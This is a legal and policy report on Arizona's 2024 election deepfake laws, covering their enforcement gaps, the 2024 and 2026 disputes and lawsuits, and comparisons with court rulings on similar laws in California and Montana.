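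Fontes's office used its chatbot during the 2024 election and credited it with diverting phone calls and saving staff time. StateScoop found that the version the office released for the 2026 elections does not let users type. Users choose from set topics, such as registration deadlines and ballot tracking, and anyone with another question gets a phone number and an email address. This makes it safer than an ordinary chatbot, though StateScoop pointed out that such a limited tool does not need AI.

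### Who can enforce the two laws

Only the person imitated can sue under the digital impersonation law, so Mayes could use it over a deepfake of herself but not on behalf of a candidate or the public.

The disclosure law creates a civil penalty but does not specify who may impose or collect it. That power probably comes from an older and more general provision, the Arizona Legislature's *16-1021. Enforcement by attorney general and county, city or town attorney*. It allows the officials below to enforce title 16, the part of Arizona's statutes that contains both deepfake laws, "through civil and criminal actions".

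| Election | Who may enforce title 16 |
|---|---|
| State office, legislature, supreme court, court of appeals, statewide ballot measures | Attorney General |
| County, city or town office, community college board, other judges, local ballot measures | County, city or town attorney |
| Special districts | County attorney or Attorney General |
| President, U.S. Senate, U.S. House | Nobody named |

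Mayes could therefore sue the creator of an unlabelled deepfake of a state legislative candidate, but her authority over deepfakes of presidential or U.S. Senate candidates is doubtful. That was a serious gap in 2024, when Arizona was a presidential swing state with an open Senate seat and no race for governor.

Leo Biasiucci, a Republican state representative, had tried to close this gap two years earlier. The Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2785* (2022) would have added members of Congress, U.S. senators and presidential electors to the Attorney General's list. It would also have let the Attorney General issue subpoenas and demand documents, which would help in tracing an anonymous creator. Section 16-1021 does not itself provide those powers. The bill died after its second reading in February 2022. Its wording suggests that Biasiucci thought the existing law left out federal races,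 but a failed bill is weak evidence of what a law means, and a court could still rule that the law covers them.

Mayes's office described its powers differently from the statute. On its 2024 complaint form, *Election Complaint Form (Civil)*, it said it could enforce certain election laws "in connection with statewide elections". This wording seems to leave out legislative races, which are held in districts but which the statute expressly includes. A U.S. Senate race is statewide in the ordinary sense, but the statute does not name it. On its current web page, *Election Complaint*, the office goes further and says it investigates complaints about "statewide elections only".

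The form also required first-hand knowledge and excluded allegations based on "second-hand information like social media posts". This discouraged the most likely complaint about a deepfake, one from a voter who saw it online. That voter would have first-hand knowledge of the post but usually not of who made it or why. The form did not mention deepfakes, so it is unclear whether the office would have accepted such a complaint.

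### Why the Secretary of State cannot simply refer a case

Under the Arizona Legislature's *Arizona Statutes § 16-938*, campaign finance complaints instead go first to the filing officer, the official who receives a campaign's financial reports. For state campaigns, this is the Secretary of State. If he finds reasonable cause to believe that someone broke the law, he notifies the Attorney General, who may then investigate and impose a penalty. The section applies "notwithstanding section 16-1021", as quoted in the Arizona House of Representatives' *House Bill 2667* (2025), so the Attorney General cannot use her general power to bypass the filing officer.

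This procedure does not appear to cover deepfakes. It applies only to listed articles of the campaign finance chapter, while the legislature put the disclosure law in chapter 7, according to BillTrack50's bill summary. Counsel Stack's *Enforcement by attorney general and county, city or town attorney* shows that chapter 7, "Penal Provisions," also contains section 16-1021. The Arizona Secretary of State's *Campaign Finance Complaint Process* includes unlawful contributions and missing advertising disclaimers in its examples of suitable complaints, but not deepfakes.

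Committees that file late pay the same daily penalty to the filing officer, according to the Arizona State Senate's fact sheet on the bill, so someone could argue that the filing officer should collect it for deepfakes too. But the Arizona State Legislature borrowed only "the civil penalty" from the campaign finance chapter, not the procedure for complaints. That procedure gives violators 20 days to correct the problem without paying anything. If it applied, someone could release an unlabelled deepfake a week before an election, delete it afterwards and owe nothing.

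The Arizona Capitol Times' *Few protections for elected officials targeted by deepfakes* (2025) offers another reading, that the creator owes the fine after a politician asks a court to intervene, but the law's text gives candidates no such role.

No court ruling or formal Attorney General opinion on these questions was found. The state's Elections Procedures Manual, which tells officials how to run elections, could not have settled them in 2024 because the edition in use was from December 2023, five months before Hobbs signed either law. The next edition took effect on December 22, 2025, according to the Arizona Secretary of State's *Arizona Election Laws & Publications*.

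On the most natural reading of the disclosure law, Fontes's office could not fine anyone under it, while Mayes's office could in at least some races. Mayes's guide nevertheless directed voters to send reports to Fontes's office. This made practical sense if the aim was to correct false information quickly, since Fontes ran the state's election website and was in regular contact with the counties. He could also pass reports to Mayes informally. But the guide did not identify the office that might seek the penalty it mentioned.

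### The 2024 record

Research for this report found no complaint, referral, investigation, lawsuit or penalty under either law in 2024, though public sources might not show a complaint that an office received and dropped. Kolodin told the Arizona Capitol Times in October 2025 that his law had never needed enforcing in the 2024 election. The newspaper paraphrased Michael Moore, the chief information security officer in Fontes's office, as recalling only "a few relatively unsophisticated deepfakes" that year.

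In 2024, Mayes warned the public, directed reports to election officials and joined other states against robocallers. She brought no case under the disclosure law, but this does not show that she was unwilling to. The law took effect late in the campaign, the best-known candidates were in federal races, and there may have been no deepfake that met its conditions.

Neither law covered the best-documented AI fake about Arizona's election. On November 3, two days before the vote, Mira Terada, head of a Russian organization called the Foundation to Battle Injustice, posted a video of herself interviewing a supposed former aide to Fontes. The anonymous man claimed that state leaders planned to rig the election for Kamala Harris. Thompson (2024), in *FAKE Video Does NOT Show Actual Insider*, a fact check for Lead Stories, reported that detection tools had found substantial evidence of AI-generated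 audio. Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, linked the video to a Russian propaganda network known as Storm-1516.

The video showed an invented insider, not a candidate, and Fontes was not running that year. The digital impersonation law probably would not have applied either, because the "aide" does not seem to have imitated a real person.

Some of the guide's advice would have been more useful. Looking for odd lighting would not have helped, since the evidence of AI was in the sound. Checking whether several sources had the same story could have misled voters, because three other accounts reposted the video within about five minutes of each other. Checking the official source would have given them the right answer. Fontes called the video "completely false, fake and fraudulent", as WFAA reported, and had already refuted it by the time federal agencies attributed it to Russian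 actors on November 4, in a joint statement published by the ODNI (2024), the office that coordinates U.S. intelligence.

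## Disputes and court rulings since the 2024 election

Arizona's deepfake laws went unused in 2024, and they had no visible effect in October 2025, when a six-second fake video of Governor Hobbs appeared on X. The video shows her promising that if she wins again, Arizonans "won't recognize" their state by the end of her term. Wendy Rogers, a Republican state senator, reposted the video, which drew more than 10,000 views.

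The Arizona Capitol Times reported that the video broke neither law. That is correct for the disclosure law, because the 90-day period before the July 2026 primary did not begin until April 22. The claim is less certain for the digital impersonation law, which is not limited to that period. Hobbs could have argued that the video would fool a reasonable viewer, which the newspaper thought possible, but the voice was not hers and the maker could have called the video satire. With the primary nine months away, she would have needed a reason other than the election to get a quick ruling.

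Priya Sundareshan, the Democratic leader in the state Senate, doubted that the 2024 laws would deter this kind of thing. Her own deepfake bill never got a hearing. Kolodin was in no hurry to add to the 2024 laws. "We've tried the light touch, now let's see how things develop," he told the newspaper.

Some of the AI material in the 2026 campaign was too cartoonish to fall under either law. The Arizona Capitol Times' *Arizona candidates turn to AI to generate campaign content* (2026) describes fundraising posts by Mark Finchem, a Republican. One showed Stephen Richer, who used to run Maricopa County's elections office, as a red-eyed villain with ballots and dollar bills falling around him. Richer made it his profile photo. The disclosure law covers only a "realistic but false" image, and this one doesn't look like a photograph. Three other disputes that year were harder to classify.

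### AI text messages in a congressional primary

In June 2026, Noah Kai Newkirk, who was challenging Representative Greg Stanton in a Democratic primary, delivered a complaint to Mayes's office asking her to investigate "AI political persuasion texts" sent to voters in the district. According to Raw Story's *Dem congressional candidate files bombshell election interference complaint with state AG* (2026), he alleged that the Israeli government was paying for the texts and that Brad Parscale, President Trump's former campaign manager, was sending them through a nonexistent organization called "Friends for Peace". Parscale's firm has a $9 million contract with the Israeli government, and the think tank Responsible Statecraft linked the firm to the texts.

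Neither deepfake law covers Newkirk's complaint, because both concern media that imitates a real person, and his public account of the complaint was about who paid for the messages. Even a text with an invented quotation from Stanton would fall outside the disclosure law, which covers only images, audio and video. The FCC's 2024 ruling does not apply either, because it is about AI voices.

Mayes's authority was also doubtful, because Arizona's general enforcement provision does not list races for Congress and foreign spending on American elections is mainly a federal matter. It is unclear whether she or Fontes took any action.

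### Chaplik's lawsuit

Joseph Chaplik, who co-sponsored the digital impersonation bill as a Republican state representative, ran for Congress in Arizona's 1st district in 2026. On July 9, twelve days before the primary, he became the first person known to have sued under the law. Phoenix New Times' *Joseph Chaplik sues for defamation over dark-money PAC’s attack ads* notes that neither the newspaper nor Gregg Leslie, director of Arizona State University's First Amendment Clinic, could find an earlier case citing either deepfake law.

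Chaplik sued Conservatives for Effective Government and its treasurer. The group is a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money if it works independently of candidates. One of its ads, a 19-second online video, said Chaplik had "failed to protect our kids" by voting against a 2025 bill on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. He had voted against an early version but for the final one. This part of the suit is an ordinary defamation claim about a misleading account of his record.

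Chaplik's claims under the deepfake laws concern the group's billboards and street signs. These showed an AI-generated picture of him in a "Worker Power" T-shirt with a black fist on it, in front of an empty office building. The text called him "Job Killer Joe Chaplik", apparently because he had opposed a bill that helped the Taser manufacturer Axon build a headquarters in Scottsdale. The signs did not disclose that the picture was AI-generated. Chaplik alleged that the group meant to deceive voters into thinking he favored unions and destroyed jobs.

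The digital impersonation law could plausibly cover the signs, because it lets candidates for Congress sue whoever ordered or paid for an advertisement. But Chaplik would have to prove that a reasonable person would think the picture showed something he really did, and that it was neither satire nor criticism. The super PAC could reply that voters know how attack signs work and would see the shirt and the empty building as a comment on his politics.

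Chaplik also asked for damages and a preliminary injunction to stop the advertisements. The deepfake law gives candidates neither remedy for a deepfake that isn't sexual, but it leaves other legal claims intact, so those requests depend on defamation. To prove defamation, a public official must show that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Leslie said judges rarely grant injunctions against speech. He thought the suit might be a way to publicize the errors in the ads, although Chaplik's campaign had not announced it.

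The law does provide for a fast declaration. If a judge had received a motion for one on Thursday, July 9, the deadline for ruling would have been Monday, July 13. On July 15, Phoenix New Times reported that the court had neither held nor scheduled a hearing. Chaplik may not have filed the separate motion that triggers the deadline.

The disclosure law helps Chaplik even less. The signs stood within 90 days of the election, had no label and clearly aimed to hurt him. If they were also realistic enough to mislead a reasonable person, the super PAC may have broken the law. But the law doesn't let a candidate sue or receive any of the penalty, and it is doubtful that Mayes could collect it in a U.S. House race. The penalty for signs that stood for 30 days would be $525, while the super PAC paid $60,000 in mid-June for digital advertising against Chaplik.

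Jay Feely, a former professional football player endorsed by Trump, won the primary on July 21, according to Reuters' *Ex-NFL player Feely projected to win Arizona's first district U.S. House primary* (2026). Feely had denied any connection with the signs. After his defeat, Chaplik had little reason left to stop the advertisements, but he could still seek defamation damages and a permanent declaration. No later report of a ruling or settlement turned up, and coverage of the suit mentions no action by Mayes or Fontes.

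### Images of Democrats supporting Biggs

In September, Lorena Austin, a Democratic state representative, said that social media images of a campaign called "Demócratas por Biggs" ("Democrats for Biggs") were fake. The images supported Andy Biggs, the Republican candidate for governor. Rummel and Barchenger reported the claim on September 11 in *Arizona Democratic lawmaker*.

Whether either law applies depends on who was in the pictures. If they showed Austin or another real Democrat, that person could sue under the digital impersonation law. If the person was also on the November ballot, the disclosure law might apply too, because the images circulated within 90 days of the election and a false endorsement of the other party's candidate can damage a politician's reputation. An official would have to show that the creator intended this damage and was not just trying to win votes for Biggs.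 If the pictures showed invented supporters, neither law would cover them.

Mayes had a stronger claim to jurisdiction in this dispute than in the other two, because she can enforce election law in races for state office and the legislature. She and Fontes were both candidates that November, so either could have faced accusations of partisanship for acting against a Republican's supporters. No reports turned up of a response from either of them or of any outcome.

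### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment protects political speech more strongly than almost any other kind, and it protects much false speech. Critics of deepfake laws fear that judges and officials will decide during a campaign which political messages are acceptable, and that the threat of a lawsuit will deter satirists as well as frauds. Leslie had a similar concern about Chaplik's injunction, which would order a group "to stop speaking during election season".

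The sponsors of Arizona's deepfake laws anticipated the free-speech objection. Kolodin told Axios (*How Arizona is trying to fight election deepfakes*, 2024) that he wanted to balance action against deepfakes with free speech, and his law normally leaves the deepfake online and gives the candidate a court declaration. Carroll's law allows even a malicious deepfake if it has a label. Michael Moore, the security chief in Fontes's office, defended labels in the Arizona Capitol Times, saying people "can still have their freedom of speech".

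Labels restrict speech less than a ban, but they may also be less effective. Chris McIsaac, who studies AI policy at the R Street Institute, a think tank, told the same newspaper that "the jury is still out" on whether they have an effect. He thought campaigns would do better to rebut fakes quickly, since they can respond faster than any court. Walker (2026) reports in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* that Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, has said AI attack ads can work even on viewers who know they are fake. If so, a label would prevent deception, but the ad could still harm the candidate. Even so, at least 28 of the roughly 31 states that regulate political deepfakes require disclosure, by Walker's count.

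### The California rulings

In August 2025, a federal trial court struck down two California laws in *Kohls v. Bonta*. The lead plaintiff, Christopher Kohls, had made a parody video of Kamala Harris with a cloned voice. AB 2839 banned people from knowingly distributing "materially deceptive" AI content about elections and let almost anyone who received it sue for damages and an injunction. AB 2655 required large online platforms to block or label political deepfakes around elections.

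The court rejected AB 2839 on free-speech grounds. It found that the law "discriminates based on content, viewpoint, and speaker", according to Wilson and Woynerowski in *Don't California My Arizona*. Such laws usually must pass the most demanding constitutional test, which requires the government to show that the restriction is narrow and serves a compelling purpose. The court concluded that AB 2839 was too broad because it covered satire, parody and political commentary as well as fraud.

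The court struck down AB 2655 for a different reason, holding that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Wilson and Woynerowski wrote in July 2026 that an appeal was pending before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, Arizona and Montana.

AB 2839, one of the two laws, was mainly a ban, though it also required labels on satire. The Arizona Capitol Times described it as a requirement to label altered campaign ads, which would make the decision look more threatening to Arizona than it is. The court did not strike down a third California law, AB 2355, which requires political committees to label their AI-generated ads.

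### The Montana order

The Montana case began with campaign mailers from the political committee Accountability in State Government. According to Kiowa County Press' *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law*, some legislators claimed that images in the mailers came from AI. They complained under a state law against using AI to misrepresent a candidate's position in campaign ads, and the committee sued in federal court. Its lawyer, Matthew Monforton, called the legislators "the biggest crybabies in the nation".

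On September 16, 2026, Judge Susan Watters barred Montana's attorney general and its Commissioner of Political Practices from enforcing the law against the committee and Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator who coordinates its advertising. *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reports that Watters based the order on free-speech concerns. She also found that the plaintiffs had good reason to fear enforcement, because of complaints during the primary and the commissioner's response to them. Despite the article's headline, the order protects only these two plaintiffs' ads and does not stop Montana from enforcing the law against others.

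An Arizona creator would find it harder to bring the same kind of suit. Someone who challenges a law before an official has enforced it generally has to show a credible threat of enforcement. Montana's commissioner had provided one, but no Arizona official is known to have used the disclosure law against anybody. The lack of enforcement also delays a ruling on whether the law is constitutional. If Mayes brought a first case, the defendant would very likely argue that it is not.

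### How Arizona's laws compare

The California and Montana decisions come from trial courts, so they do not bind any court in Arizona, though a judge there might find their reasoning persuasive. A Ninth Circuit decision would bind Arizona's federal courts. But the appeal over AB 2655 is about the duties of platforms, and both Arizona laws exempt platforms, so the appeal is unlikely to settle much about Arizona's laws.

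Wilson and Woynerowski, lawyers at Holtzman Vogel, argue that Arizona's laws are constitutional and that other states should copy them. But Ventura, then a law student, thought their constitutionality would remain unclear until someone challenged the laws in court. Wilson and Woynerowski have a good case on several points, though they write as if the matter were settled.

The first is intent. AB 2839 applied to people who knowingly distributed deceptive content. Arizona's disclosure law also requires intent to injure the candidate's reputation, and its digital impersonation law requires intent to pass the deepfake off as real.

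Both Arizona laws also exempt satire, even without a label. Wilson and Woynerowski give the example of videos in which supporters of Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles in 2026, portrayed him as Batman and as a Jedi. These videos would be lawful in Arizona without a label, both because they are satire and because their makers were trying to help him.

To defend its label requirement, Arizona can cite *Citizens United*, the 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld disclaimers on political advertisements. But Arizona's label discloses how an advertisement was made, rather than who was responsible for it, as those disclaimers did. A court might think that creators should not have to undermine their own message with such a label. The law does not dictate the label's wording or size, which helps Arizona's case.

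Arizona's penalties are also far lighter than California's, since a candidate can normally win only a declaration and the fine for creators is small. The Arizona State Legislature instructed courts to interpret the digital impersonation law narrowly in favor of "free and open discourse". The disclosure law's small fines make it a poor deterrent, but they would help the state defend it, because few people would give up lawful speech for fear of a $10 fine.

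The disclosure law is more vulnerable to a claim of viewpoint discrimination, which Wilson and Woynerowski do not discuss in relation to Arizona. The law requires a label on a fake that attacks a candidate but not on an equally false one that flatters the candidate. A challenger could argue that this favors one side of a political argument, a fault the California court found in AB 2839. Arizona could answer that defamation law has always dealt only with falsehoods that hurt someone's reputation. But a defamation plaintiff usually has to show actual harm or a statement of a kind that the law presumes harmful, whereas the disclosure law considers only the creator's intent.

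### Mayes since 2024

In 2025, Mayes joined other attorneys general in a letter opposing a proposed ten-year federal ban on enforcing state AI laws. The ban could have prevented her from enforcing the disclosure law, which she had not yet used. Her statement on the letter did not mention elections. The Senate removed the ban from the budget bill that July by 99 votes to 1.

Mayes and Fontes both ran for re-election in November 2026. The winners of those races will be in office during the 2028 election, when the best-known candidates on the ballot will again be running for president, an office that Arizona's enforcement provision does not mention.
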